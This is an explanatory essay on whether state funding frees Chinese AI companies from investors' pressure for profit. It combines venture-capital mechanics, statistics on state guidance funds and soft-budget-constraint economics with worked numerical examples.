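# Does state priority free Chinese AI companies from investor pressure for returns, and what does that mean for China's AI investment boom?

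## Who pays for AI in China?

Funding for artificial intelligence in China comes mainly from the earnings of large technology companies, investment funds that draw on state money, bank loans, and stock markets. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang dates the government's active role in the industry to 2017, when it designated AI a strategic technology. The state has since tightened its control over the supply of venture capital, and many observers infer that Chinese AI companies no longer have to satisfy investors who want profits. Testing that inference requires knowing who the investors are and how they press for profit.

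### How venture capital works

Venture capital is money that investors put into young, unlisted companies in exchange for shares. An AI start-up may spend for years before it earns much, and it rarely has assets a bank would accept as collateral, so it sells shares instead of borrowing. Investors expect most of these companies to do poorly and count on a few large successes to cover the losses.

Kwan, in *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*, describes the parties involved. Limited partners supply the money; they can be insurers, pension funds, companies or governments. A general partner, the firm that manages the fund, picks the investments. The fund holds the shares and the start-ups get the cash. Most Chinese venture funds are limited partnerships, in which, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), the general partner bears unlimited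 liability. ("Private equity" strictly means investment in more mature unlisted companies, but Chinese statistics often lump the two together.)

Investors fund start-ups in stages. Suppose a start-up sells 20% of its shares for 100 million yuan, which values the company at 500 million, and the money lasts eighteen months. It must then raise more. If it has done well, new investors might pay 300 million yuan for 15%, which values the company at 2 billion. The first investor's stake shrinks from 20% to 17% but is now worth 340 million on paper. If the company has done badly, it must either close or sell shares at a lower price than before, which investors call a down round.

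However, a fund can't distribute a paper gain to its investors until it exits through a stock-market listing, a sale of the whole company, or a sale of its shares to another investor. General partners watch a ratio called distributions to paid-in capital, the cash a fund has returned divided by the cash its limited partners have put in. Alan Song of the venture firm SBCVC said in Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) that once a company's valuation has risen far enough, his firm needs to sell at least some of its shares to keep that ratio up. Exits have also slowed. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a study for the data company PitchBook, puts the median time to exit for Chinese AI companies at nearly ten years in 2025, up from five or six in the late 2010s.

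Investors can push a company toward profit by refusing to join the next round, selling their shares, or writing protections into the contract. One such protection is a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back their shares if, for example, it fails to go public by an agreed date. Profit discipline is the pressure that these powers create. It starts with the limited partners, since a general partner who returns no cash will struggle to raise another fund. Kwan argues that limited partners largely determine what a fund invests in and how much risk it takes. If the limited partner is a government that cares more about domestic chips than about cash, the pressure may be weaker from the start.

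### The four sources

In AI, technology companies spend their own earnings mainly on data centres and the chips inside them. Researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University forecast that the leading technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the three big telecoms operators would together invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, up 179.9 billion yuan from 2024 (China Banking News, *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, 2025). A yuan was worth about 14 US cents in 2025. Alibaba alone planned to invest more than 380 billion yuan over three years. The state owns the telecoms operators, so this investment is not purely private.

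Some state money comes through ordinary budgets. China Banking News puts the government's science and technology spending in 2025 at 1.24 trillion yuan, but that covers all of science, so it is a poor guide to spending on AI. State investment funds, which get their money mainly from government budgets, state-owned companies or state banks, are a more direct channel. They have mainly funded semiconductors. According to Wang, the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. In January 2025 two ministries set up a 60-billion-yuan AI fund for early-stage companies in areas from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars. A national venture fund of 100 billion yuan, for AI and other priority technologies, followed within the year.

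Bank loans go to companies that can service a debt. Loans outstanding to small and medium-sized technology companies reached 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, 21.2% more than a year earlier, China Banking News reports. This figure covers all technology, not just AI. A lender earns no more if the borrower becomes a giant, so loans are poorly suited to speculative training runs and better suited to buying equipment or filling orders. Banks have also begun to buy shares through investment subsidiaries, and in September 2024 regulators extended a pilot scheme for this from Shanghai to 18 cities.

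Companies that have outgrown private funding rounds can raise money on the stock market, where their early investors can also sell their shares. In January 2026 the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, whose main business is building large AI models, and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong within eight days. Tng and George put the combined proceeds at $2.4 billion. Once a company has listed, its shareholders can sell on any trading day, so they put a different sort of pressure on it than a fund manager who has to wait ten years.

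### How the state became the main venture investor

Foreign firms built the Chinese venture market. IDG Capital and Sequoia China introduced staged investment, preferred shares (which give investors a claim on the proceeds ahead of ordinary shareholders) and the practice of listing overseas. Foreign money also financed the early growth of Alibaba and Tencent. Foreign capital's share of the money raised in the market fell from 91% in 2006, according to Kwan, to 2% in 2025.

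Wang finds the same retreat in deal data, with deals that included a foreign investor falling from 54.8% of Chinese venture deal value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. Tng and George, who look only at AI deals, find a foreign share that peaked at 9–10% between 2018 and 2021, fell to 3.7% in 2023 and recovered to 7.1% in 2025. The foreign share varies enormously by database, but both sets of figures show that it had fallen by 2023.

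Private Chinese money shrank as well. New asset-management rules in 2018 restricted wealth-management products, a kind of pooled savings that had been the largest source of private domestic funding. In 2021 regulators cracked down on technology companies. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour, then targeted Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and other consumer internet companies. They also opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi around the time of its New York listing, and Didi eventually had to delist. Meanwhile, the United States threatened to expel Chinese companies from its exchanges in a dispute over auditing. This put venture funds' returns at risk even on good investments, because most start-ups had been aiming to list in New York, where the funds could sell their stakes.

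Foreign investors were pulling back from China before the US restricted outbound investment. President Biden's August 2023 order, which took effect in January 2025, banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and required notice of others. In the first half of 2023, foreign investors took part in 10% of deals in Greater China, the lowest share PitchBook (2023) had recorded. S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) found that the value of rounds with American venture investors fell 52% in 2023, to $3.93 billion, after a fall the year before. The order probably sped up this retreat. Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* (2026) describes multinational investors who now work alongside local government funds instead of investing from offshore.

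The state was already a major investor before the crackdown. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* traces the turning point to 2014, when a revised Budget Law let higher authorities claw back money that local governments had left idle for more than two years. To avoid losing it, local officials put the money into government guidance funds, which are state funds meant to draw other investors into sectors the government has chosen. *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025*, a report by the data company Zerone, China Merchants Bank and Cailianshe (2025), covers limited partners, the investors who supply private equity funds with money. It found that state-controlled institutions supplied 80.3% of the money that institutional limited partners committed in 2020, before the crackdown, and 88.8% in 2024.

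The state-controlled share rose over those four years because state-controlled institutions cut their commitments less than other investors did. Total commitments fell from about 2.07 trillion yuan in 2020 to 1.28 trillion in 2024, which implies that state-controlled institutions committed about a third less and everyone else about two thirds less. The total did not grow again until 2025. In the first eleven months of that year, institutions committed 1.4 trillion yuan, 10% more than in all of 2024, according to Zerone's *湖南省私募股权市场发展报告* (2025), a report on Hunan province that opens with national figures. The Big Fund, the national social security fund and the finance ministry together supplied 256 billion yuan of that 1.4 trillion.

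The change altered what fund managers do. Jin Yuhang, whose firm Dingxing Quantum had raised its money mostly from private investors, complained in Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)* (2025) that he had "turned into the Minister of Investment Promotion". New rules have since made things harder for independent firms. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a directive known as Document No. 54, under which local regulators vet would-be fund managers before they can register as businesses. According to Caixin's (2026) analysis of the new rules, regulators ask who the limited partners will be, while the limited partners wait to see whether the manager will qualify. Teams with a state-owned parent avoid this problem because they can satisfy both sides from the start. No new manager registered that month, for the first time in the registration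 system's twelve years, and over the first half of 2026 one fund registered for every 18 that deregistered.

### Which share is the state's?

Published figures for the state's share of venture capital range from 41% to more than 90%. They cover different years and are based on different definitions of "the state".

| Figure | Year | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 2023 | State-backed and government-affiliated limited partners' contribution to yuan funds | Lighthouse Capital, in KrASIA |
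| 52.5% | 2024 | Guidance funds, local state capital and state funds of funds, as a share of institutional commitments | Zerone and its partners |
| 82% | 2024 | State-owned capital, as a share of new contributions by limited partners | Wang |
| 88.8% | 2024 | Government bodies and all state-controlled institutions, as a share of institutional commitments | Zerone and its partners |

*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) gives the figure of more than 90% for 2025. Chen takes it from Zerone and compares it with just under 79% in 2021, which matches Zerone's broad measure for that year. The 2025 figure therefore continues the series that stood at 88.8% in 2024. It does not continue the 41%, and comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the share doubled in two years. Wang's 82% falls between Zerone's two figures for the same year and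 probably reflects a different database or definition.

The narrow measure (52.5%) and the broad one (88.8%) cover the same market in the same year, but they differ in how they treat money from state-controlled financial institutions. For example, the investment arm of ICBC, China's largest state bank, committed 52.7 billion yuan to funds in 2024. The broad measure counts that money as state money because the state controls the bank, while the narrow measure classes it under financial institutions. A bank or an insurer may well want a profit on its money, even if the state owns it. The narrow measure is therefore the better guide to how much venture money comes with a policy purpose. It too has risen, to 62.5% in the first eleven months of 2025.

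Caixin reports that state-backed general partners made up just over a third of fund managers in mid-2026 and ran 71% of the capital. These figures show who manages the money rather than who supplies it.

None of these figures is specific to AI. Zerone covers funds registered in China, in every sector, and largely misses the offshore dollar funds that have also backed Chinese start-ups. The commitments it counts are promises that may be paid late or never. The closest measure for AI itself is a count of deals. Tng and George find government-linked investors in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018. Venture firms still took part in far more, but many of them were investing money from state limited partners. A count of direct deals therefore understates the state's role, while "over 90%" overstates it.

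### The boom of 2026

Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to data from the start-up database ITjuzi, published by Yicai Global in September. Across all sectors, Caixin reports, investment funds raised 1.05 trillion yuan in the same six months, almost 50% more than a year earlier, and invested 565.4 billion yuan, up 32%. Nearly 68% of the investment went to information technology, chips and biotechnology. Much of the money went to very young companies and to billion-yuan rounds for the leading AI companies, while companies in between were left short of funding.

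PitchBook counts far less money but shows the same acceleration. Tng and George record $9.1 billion of AI venture deals in 2026 up to April 12, compared with $10.5 billion in all of 2025 and a peak of $23.3 billion in 2021. On either count, venture funding for AI in 2025 was well below the 490 billion yuan that Zhang's team expected the technology and telecoms companies to invest. The state leads in venture capital, but most of the money for Chinese AI comes from elsewhere.

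The rush to invest has also given start-ups more power to set terms. Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital told Yicai Global that start-ups now quote investors different prices depending on whether they sign within three days, a week or a month. Benjamin Zhou of Jinqiu Capital said that some of his companies were running two or three funding rounds at once although little about their business had changed. Both men work for investment firms that compete for these deals. A start-up with many interested investors can ignore any one of them, so some of the freedom that Chinese AI companies had in 2026 came from the boom itself. They would have had that freedom in a boom funded by private money too.

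## Why would state priority weaken the pressure for profit, and is that good or bad?

State priority might free Chinese AI companies from pressure for profit for longer than an investment boom does, because the freedom a boom gives can end when the boom ends. If the state values AI for reasons other than financial return, it may weaken the pressure on a company, a sector or a fund to make a profit. When people call Chinese AI "insulated", they mean that this pressure is weaker.

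The argument has four steps:

1. The state values AI for security and growth. Kam (2026), in *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"*, writes that China's AI start-ups increasingly have the role of turning the country's manufacturing strength into higher productivity and technological self-reliance.
2. State funds therefore accept lower returns, or wait longer for them. Analysts at China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a state-backed investment bank, wrote in January 2026 that state and private capital differ in the returns they expect, their time horizons and the sectors they choose, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power*.
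3. Companies with state backing can therefore run losses for longer. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* describes state capital as able to take on long-term projects such as data centres and power grids.
4. Investment therefore continues when private money would stop. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) expects China to endure a crash better than its Western competitors.

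Each of these sources supports part of the argument, but none defends all of it, and it can fail at several steps. A ministry may be patient while the officials who run its fund are not. A patient fund may own 5% of a company whose other shareholders want their money back. And a company that never took state money gets no direct benefit from the state's patience. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin pointed out in Science|Business in 2025 that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese model developer, had drawn its funding mainly from its founder's hedge fund. He said five other admired start-ups in Hangzhou had benefited from China's innovation policies but had not emerged through guidance funds or state procurement either.

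### Companies, the sector and fund managers

People who call Chinese AI insulated may be making any of three claims. The first is that a given AI company can lose money for longer because its state investors won't pull out. The second is that total investment in Chinese AI would hold up in a downturn, whatever happened to individual companies. The third is that state fund managers won't be blamed when investments fail.

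These claims are largely independent. A government can keep a sector's funding steady while letting most of its companies fail, as long as new ones replace them. It can also rescue a few favourites while total investment collapses. But the claim about companies depends partly on the claim about managers. A manager who expects punishment for every loss has good reason to demand repayment from a struggling start-up, however strongly the central government supports AI.

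Wang comes closest to arguing that state priority frees AI companies from pressure for profit. Chinese financiers have warned of a bubble in early-stage AI, where valuations have risen faster than revenues and money keeps flowing to companies with no clear path to profit. Wang thinks these are more likely signs of industrial policy than of a bubble. But the financiers also cite roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered within two years, despite any protection the state offers. Most of these companies probably never had a state investor, so the figure is better evidence about typical AI companies than about those the state favours.

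Bamboo Works limits the claim differently, by contrasting state capital with the large listed technology companies, whose AI spending directly reduces their profits. Alibaba's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres) reached 67.68 billion yuan in the April–June quarter, about 75% more than a year earlier, and its net profit fell by about 75%. Alibaba then sold new shares to raise about $10.2 billion, so it still faces pressure from shareholders.

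CICC's analysts used the different expectations of state and private capital to explain why China had concentrated on underlying technologies such as advanced chips, while the United States put its money into data centres and the energy to run them. That supports the idea that state funds have different goals from private investors, but it doesn't establish that state-backed companies are under less pressure for profit, a view often attributed to the analysts.

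Chatham House says China's AI sector is "more insulated" from financial turbulence, "though not watertight", because it draws on a mixture of state investment, subsidies and private capital, because the work has spread to universities, small companies and hedge funds, and because Chinese developers have favoured cheap open models over expensive breakthroughs. Only part of this is about state protection. The comment also assumed that language models had reached a plateau, which progress in 2026 has refuted, but its point about funding can hold without that assumption.

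Low spending is a rival explanation for the same resilience. *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025) cites a UBS Securities analyst who put the 2025 capital expenditure of China's internet companies at about 400 billion yuan, a tenth of what their American peers spent. The analyst also saw no sign of circular financing, in which suppliers fund the customers who buy from them. CICC estimated a smaller spending gap, about six to one. On this account, the sector is safer because it has less to lose, and the state has little to do with it. The difference between the two explanations matters once Chinese companies start to spend heavily, as Alibaba now does, because restraint would no longer protect them but a committed state still might.

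*America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin Global, takes almost the opposite view of the sector. It warns of an investment slump that could leave China permanently behind, and urges the state to mobilise public funds and bank credit for AI infrastructure. This warning would be unnecessary if state priority already guaranteed enough investment.

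The claim about fund managers gets the least attention, although much of the argument depends on it. Xi Jinping's government has called on investors to "invest early, small, long-term and in hard sciences", according to Science|Business. Officials who follow this instruction will back many companies that fail. A national AI strategy doesn't guarantee that their superiors will forgive these failures, because that depends on audit rules and career incentives.

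### Why rescue can be rational and still wasteful

The standard economic objection to insulating companies from pressure for profit comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai. Writing about socialist economies around 1980, he observed that state enterprises gave little attention to profit because they expected the government to cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint, and the term applies to any organisation that behaves this way because it expects a rescue.

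Most explanations of soft budgets were political, such as governments rescuing factories to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a funder who cares only about profit can also end up rescuing projects. In their model, founders know whether their projects are good, but the funder finds out only after spending money.

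Suppose a good project costs 100 and returns 150. A bad project looks the same at the start but needs another 100 before it returns 120. By the time the funder discovers this, it can't recover the first 100. Spending another 100 to get 120 is better than stopping and getting nothing, so the funder continues. Over the whole project, it spends 200 to get 120, a loss of 80.

The funder would like to threaten to stop any project that turns out to be bad. But carrying out the threat would cost the funder 20, and founders can work that out. A bad project that runs to completion still pays its founder a salary and builds their reputation. If founders prefer this to having no project at all, bad founders will apply along with good ones. Funding is then worthwhile only if the gains on good projects outweigh the losses on bad ones. With a share *p* of good projects, that requires 50*p* > 80(1 − *p*),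 or *p* above 61.5%.

Rescuing bad projects can greatly reduce a funder's profit even when funding remains profitable overall. Suppose seven out of ten founders are good. A funder who can't resist rescuing the bad ones spends 1,300, gets back 1,410 and makes 110. If the funder could credibly threaten to stop funding bad projects, only the seven good founders would seek funding, because the others would lose by starting a project that was going to be shut down. The funder would then spend 700 and make 350.

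Now suppose the funder is a state that also values each finished project apart from any profit, because a domestic chip or model reduces dependence on foreign suppliers.

| Value the state puts on a finished project | Net value of a good project | Net value of a bad project | Share of good projects needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −80 | More than 61.5% |
| 40 | 90 | −40 | More than 30.8% |
| 80 | 130 | 0 | Any share above zero |

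If the state values each finished project at 40, a state fund facing four good founders and six bad ones would lose 280 in cash but count the ten finished projects as worth 400, leaving it 120 ahead. An auditor who looked only at the cash would call the loss waste, while the state would call it the price of ten finished projects. Both calculations are correct, so the verdict depends on whether a finished project is really worth 40 to the country.

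It also depends on which projects deserve the bonus, since a domestic chip that nobody can use does little for self-reliance. If only good projects bring the extra 40, the break-even share rises from 30.8% to 47.1%.

Placing a high value on AI justifies more spending, but it also makes it harder to deter founders whom the state itself would rather not fund. Suppose a worse project would return only 70 after the second 100. A profit-seeking funder would refuse to put in the second 100, and the founder, knowing this, would stay away. A state that added 40 for completion would count the return as 110 and continue. It would lose 130 in cash overall, or 90 after counting the bonus. Dewatripont and Maskin make this point about a planner who counts the founder's benefits as well as its own profit. Such a planner rescues projects more readily, which makes the problem worse. The same logic applies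 when the state values a strategic goal.

### Is the Chinese state one funder or many?

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the funding among investors. Suppose the first funder has only 100, so a bad project needs a second investor to finish. That investor can't see how well the first has supervised the company, and will want a share of the proceeds. The first funder then keeps less of the gain from its supervision, so it supervises less. The expected return from finishing might fall from 120 to 90. Nobody will pay 100 for an expected return of 90, so the project stops, and founders with bad projects who foresee this never apply.

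Each stage of a project costs 1. Π\* is what a single funder can expect from finishing a bad project, after the cost of supervision, and Π\*\* is the lower figure when there are two funders. When founders gain from completion and lose from termination, and Π\* > 1 > Π\*\*, a single funder finances every project, while two funders finance only good ones. In the example, Π\* is 1.2 and Π\*\* is 0.9.

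So in this model, a budget is hard because the original investor can't pay again by itself, not because the investor is private. Dewatripont and Maskin say that by a bank's size they mean its liquidity, and that a central government is soft because it can print money, which makes it too liquid. A Chinese city's guidance fund can't print money. It has a fixed amount of capital, much of it already committed, and a company that runs out of cash may need a new investor from another city. On this reading, China's venture market could have quite hard budgets even though the state supplies most of the money.

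By contrast, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* that where the state owns everything, its enterprises are really divisions of one firm, because the same government controls them all. If Beijing can tell a state bank or a state-owned company to step in when a city fund runs out of money, having many funds makes little difference. China today is somewhere between these descriptions. Its local governments compete with one another and have their own budgets, but they answer to the same party. I think the answer varies by company. A national chip champion can probably count on a second funder, while an ordinary software start-up in a second-tier city probably can't.

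Guo and colleagues also extend the theory to new technology and private companies. They argue that when a project is so novel that nobody can estimate its odds, choosing carefully beforehand does little good, and the ability to stop failures matters most. Large corporations that fund research internally lack this ability because, like a planner, they pay for every stage themselves. They can fix this by sharing projects with outside investors. Guo and colleagues found that drug companies with more research alliances invented more new types of drug, although this may be because strong researchers attract more partners. If the theory is right, soft budgets are a risk inside Alibaba or Tencent as well as in state funds.

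Kornai counted 87 revolutionary innovations made while the Soviet Union existed, 86 of which came from capitalist economies. The count is weaker evidence about China than it seems, because China has many private founders who can keep the rewards of success and the Soviet Union had none.

### Screening too strictly

A funder that can't stop bad projects can instead protect itself by being very careful about which projects it starts. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) studies how bureaucratic screening beforehand replaces termination afterwards. Screening rejects some promising projects by mistake and delays the rest, and it may reduce the number of projects that pursue the same aim in parallel.

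The earlier figures show why a funder would still use a committee to screen projects. Suppose 50 of 100 founders have good projects and the other 50 have bad ones. Funding all of them loses 1,500 if the funder rescues the bad ones. If a committee passes 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad, the funder makes 1,200 instead. But the committee turns away ten good projects, and a funder who could credibly threaten to stop funding bad projects would make 2,500 without a committee.

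Qian and Xu's theory predicts that state money does harm through excessive caution as well as through the reckless spending on hopeless companies that people usually picture. The signs of that caution would be long approval processes, a preference for companies that look safe, and good ideas that never get a first cheque. Whether Chinese state funds really choose worse companies has to be checked against data on their investments.

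Qian and Xu find that the losses grow when people know little about a project in advance and when the research stage is cheap. Trying many projects and stopping most of them makes most sense when the projects are cheap and uncertain. Qian and Xu use this to explain why centralised economies did so badly in computers but not in nuclear power or aerospace.

### The case for patient capital

Supporters of state investment describe the same behaviour as patient capital, meaning money whose owner accepts a long wait and a high risk of loss. Their case has three main parts.

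One argument for weakening the pressure for profit is that knowledge spills over. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models can't charge everyone who learns from it, so private investors, who count only what the company earns, will spend too little. The Caixin Global commentary argues that America's stock-market bubble usefully pushes private investment in AI up towards the level society needs, and that China, which lacks such an exuberant market, must use industrial policy instead. According to The Star, the economist Michael Spence made a related argument about competition, that finishing third would be far worse than overinvestment or inefficiency.

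Spillovers are one good reason for the extra 40 in the table. But they often come from the attempt, even if the product is never finished. Engineers at a failing start-up, for example, take what they learned with them when it closes. In that case the state should fund first stages generously but be as strict as any private investor about second ones, because spillovers are a weaker reason to rescue a project than to subsidize its start.

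A better argument for continued funding is that some good projects take a long time to pay off. Dewatripont and Maskin, whose model supplies the case against soft budgets, also say that divided funders are too short-sighted. When a second round is hard to raise, excellent slow projects lose funding along with bad ones, so capable founders settle for quick, modest projects. The model can have two stable outcomes, one with small funders and quick projects and one with large funders and long projects. Where both are possible, the long-term outcome is better for some people and worse for nobody. Dewatripont and Maskin associate the long-term outcome with German and Japanese finance, and the short-term one with British and American finance.

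Suppose good founders can also choose a project that costs 100 twice and returns 280, for a profit of 80 compared with 50 on the quick project. A patient funder gets these projects but also funds the bad ones, losing 80 on each. If eight in ten founders are good, the patient funder earns 480 and a strict funder earns 400. If six in ten are good, the patient funder earns 160 and the strict one earns 300. The two earn the same when 72.7% of founders are good, so patience is more profitable when founders are mostly good, and a country with many opportunists chasing subsidies would do better with strict funders.

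Even investors who are willing to wait for returns may worry that others won't. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2016) models investors who expect future funding to be scarce and therefore back less innovative companies. Very novel technologies may need a hot market to get through their early years. A state that reliably funded later rounds could reduce that worry, as could a boom while it lasted.

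The rest of the case concerns founders' willingness to take risks. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) considers someone who works for two periods and can use either a familiar method or a new one in each. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one probably does worse, but if it succeeds once, its expected chance of succeeding again rises to 75%. A person who can switch back after a failure should try the new method if its initial chance of success is at least 40%. Learning whether the new method works better justifies accepting a chance up to ten percentage points lower at first.

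An employee who will be fired after one failure won't risk trying new methods. Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and then rewards long-run success. The threat of termination has an ambiguous effect, since it pushes people towards familiar methods but also stops them from shirking. State money that forgave failure without rewarding success would therefore match only half of Manso's contract. Founders who own shares still gain from success, but an official who manages a fund on a fixed salary does not.

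Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies that had gone public with venture backing were significantly more innovative when their investors were more tolerant of failure, especially where the risk of failure was high. They measured each venture firm's tolerance by its willingness to keep investing in companies that were doing badly. They report that the matching of tolerant investors with innovative companies does not explain the result.

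The tolerance that Tian and Wang measure is almost exactly the softness that Dewatripont and Maskin model. In both cases, an investor funds a company again after seeing it disappoint. Whether that is wise depends on how many of the disappointing companies are just slow to succeed. Tian and Wang's sample can't show this because it includes only companies that went public. It leaves out companies that raised a second and third round and still failed, which is where the cost of tolerance would show up.

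*Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) argues that tolerance of failure makes founders more willing to experiment but investors less willing to pay for experiments, because an investor who has promised to continue has given up the option to stop. Suppose a first test costs 10 and full development costs 100. A radical idea has a 10% chance of passing the test, after which the product is worth 250; if it fails, it is worth nothing. An investor who can stop after a failed test expects to make 5, while one who has promised to continue expects to lose 85. A more conventional idea, with an 80% chance of passing and a product worth 150, has an expected profit of 30 for the first investor and 10 for the second. The tolerant investor therefore funds only the conventional idea. If every investor competes for founders by promising tolerance, there may be nobody left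 to fund the radical one.

They allow one exception, for some radical projects that can go ahead only with a funder who doesn't need a profit, such as the Manhattan Project and the moon landing. Those projects were in nuclear and aerospace, the two industries in which Qian and Xu found that centralised economies had kept up. In both, the state had a clear goal, and the early research was too expensive for hundreds of small teams to try.

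Some Chinese AI work, such as making advanced chips at home, looks like that. It costs a great deal, and foreign companies have already shown that the chips are possible, so a patient state has a reasonable chance of spending well. New AI products and research ideas look more like the computer industry that Qian and Xu had in mind, where first attempts are cheap and it is hard to predict which will work. For these, their theory implies that funders do better if they try many things and stop most of them.

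## How does state money reach an AI company, and who along the way wants it back?

The Chinese government usually doesn't decide when a start-up has to pay back its investors, so the government's patience usually doesn't help the start-up. The central government puts its venture money into funds that invest in other funds, and the people who finally choose the companies have shorter deadlines than the ministry that supplied the money. Wang argues that even when the government has a 20-year horizon, start-ups often face demands for returns within three to five years.

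### From the finance ministry to a start-up

The national venture capital guidance fund shows how state money reaches young companies. The finance ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, launched it on 26 December 2025. The central government supplied 100 billion yuan, raised by issuing very long-term debt, according to The Edge Singapore. Officials said in Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) that the fund will last 20 years and that at least 70% of its capital should go to seed and early-stage companies. Guo Fangming of the finance ministry likened the fund to an "angel investor", someone who backs a company when it is little more than an idea.

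A national fund company invests in three regional funds, for the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. The regional funds put most of their money into sub-funds, which buy shares in companies. Officials plan more than 600 sub-funds. Ouyang (2025) reports in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* that no regional fund may be the largest investor in a sub-fund, and that the average sub-fund may not exceed 1 billion yuan. According to Caixin's *China launches $14 billion state fund to back strategic tech industries* (2025), the fund gives priority to companies valued below 500 million yuan and caps each investment at 50 million yuan.

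Early reports disagreed about the size of the three regional funds. Ouyang put their combined size at more than 50 billion yuan, while China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025) put each fund above 50 billion. The higher figure now looks right, at least for the Beijing region. That fund's registered capital rose from 29.6 billion yuan to 50 billion in February 2026, when a group of financial institutions joined it, according to Securities Times (证券时报, 2026). Three of these institutions were insurers, which have to pay policyholders.

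Suppose an AI start-up sells shares to a sub-fund for 30 million yuan. If a regional fund supplied 20% of the sub-fund's capital, 6 million of that came from the regional fund. If each of the three regional funds has 50 billion yuan, and the central government's whole 100 billion passes through them, then two thirds of the 6 million, or 4 million, is central money. The other 26 million comes from insurers, state companies, city governments and private investors, who may not share the ministry's 20-year horizon. Officials want this mix because the fund is meant to draw in other people's money, but the more outside money a sub-fund attracts, the less difference the ministry's long horizon makes.

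With its investments capped at 50 million yuan, this fund could pay for a small robotics or software company's first engineers, but it would be little help to a developer that needs billions to train large models.

City governments run similar chains. Shanghai has three funds of funds, for chips, biomedicine and AI. In January 2026 they picked 17 sub-funds, six of them in AI, from 53 applications, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The funds of funds plan to contribute 4.71 billion yuan, about a fifth of the sub-funds' combined 22.89 billion. The sub-funds' managers have to raise the rest from other investors.

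### Promised money and invested money

Headlines about state funds tend to use the largest available number. In Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026), a science ministry official put the national guidance fund's "estimated total scale" at 1 trillion yuan. The central government supplied a tenth of that, and officials hope to attract the rest over the fund's life.

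| Fund | Target | Committed | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National venture capital guidance fund | 1 trillion yuan, including outside money | 100 billion yuan from the central government, plus outside money in the regional funds | 20 years | Early-stage companies in strategic technologies |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | No separate target given | 60 billion yuan | Not given | Early-stage AI companies, from computing power and data to robots |
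| All guidance funds, excluding infrastructure partnerships, to end of 2024 | 10.39 trillion yuan | 6.44 trillion yuan | Nominally 15–20 years | Sectors that central and local governments choose |

The figures for the AI fund and for all guidance funds come from Wang. Funds start investing well after they make commitments. At the national fund's launch, the regional funds signed agreements with 49 sub-funds and 27 companies, but Ouyang describes these as statements of intent. *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that by mid-March 2026 the Beijing-region fund had contracts with four sub-funds and one company and had made its first payments.

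Guozhi, a state-backed investment firm in Shanghai, manages the 60 billion yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund. Wang reports that part of this money came from the third phase of the Big Fund for chips, so adding the two funds together counts that part twice.

Wang also cites a larger total for all guidance funds, 7.7 trillion yuan, which includes public-private partnerships that build infrastructure. Excluding those partnerships, the funds had secured 62% of their target by the end of 2024. Even this overstates the cash available, because it measures registered capital, which investors have promised but may not have paid in. According to Wang, nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies. Much of the 7.7 trillion yuan may never have reached any company, so we can't assume that AI received a quarter of it, or almost 2 trillion.

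### What each decision-maker has to show

The ministries at the top can wait because their stated aims, technological self-reliance and new industries, don't depend on any single start-up. Pressure grows further down the chain, but it isn't always for profit.

Wang writes that local officials change posts every three to five years and choose investments that will show progress before their next review. Liang Sumin of Inno Investment Bank told KrASIA that state-backed investments usually come with calculations of jobs, taxes, economic output and fixed assets, and that many need approval at a meeting of party secretaries. A new factory does well on all these measures, while a small team working on a better training method might do badly on them for years even if its research is going well.

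Officials often write these aims into a reinvestment requirement, a condition that their money, or a multiple of it, be invested locally. If a city puts 100 million yuan into a fund and sets the multiple at 1.5, the fund's manager must get 150 million yuan invested in the city, perhaps by persuading portfolio companies to open an office or a production line there. Wang finds that companies often put off longer-term work to meet such targets.

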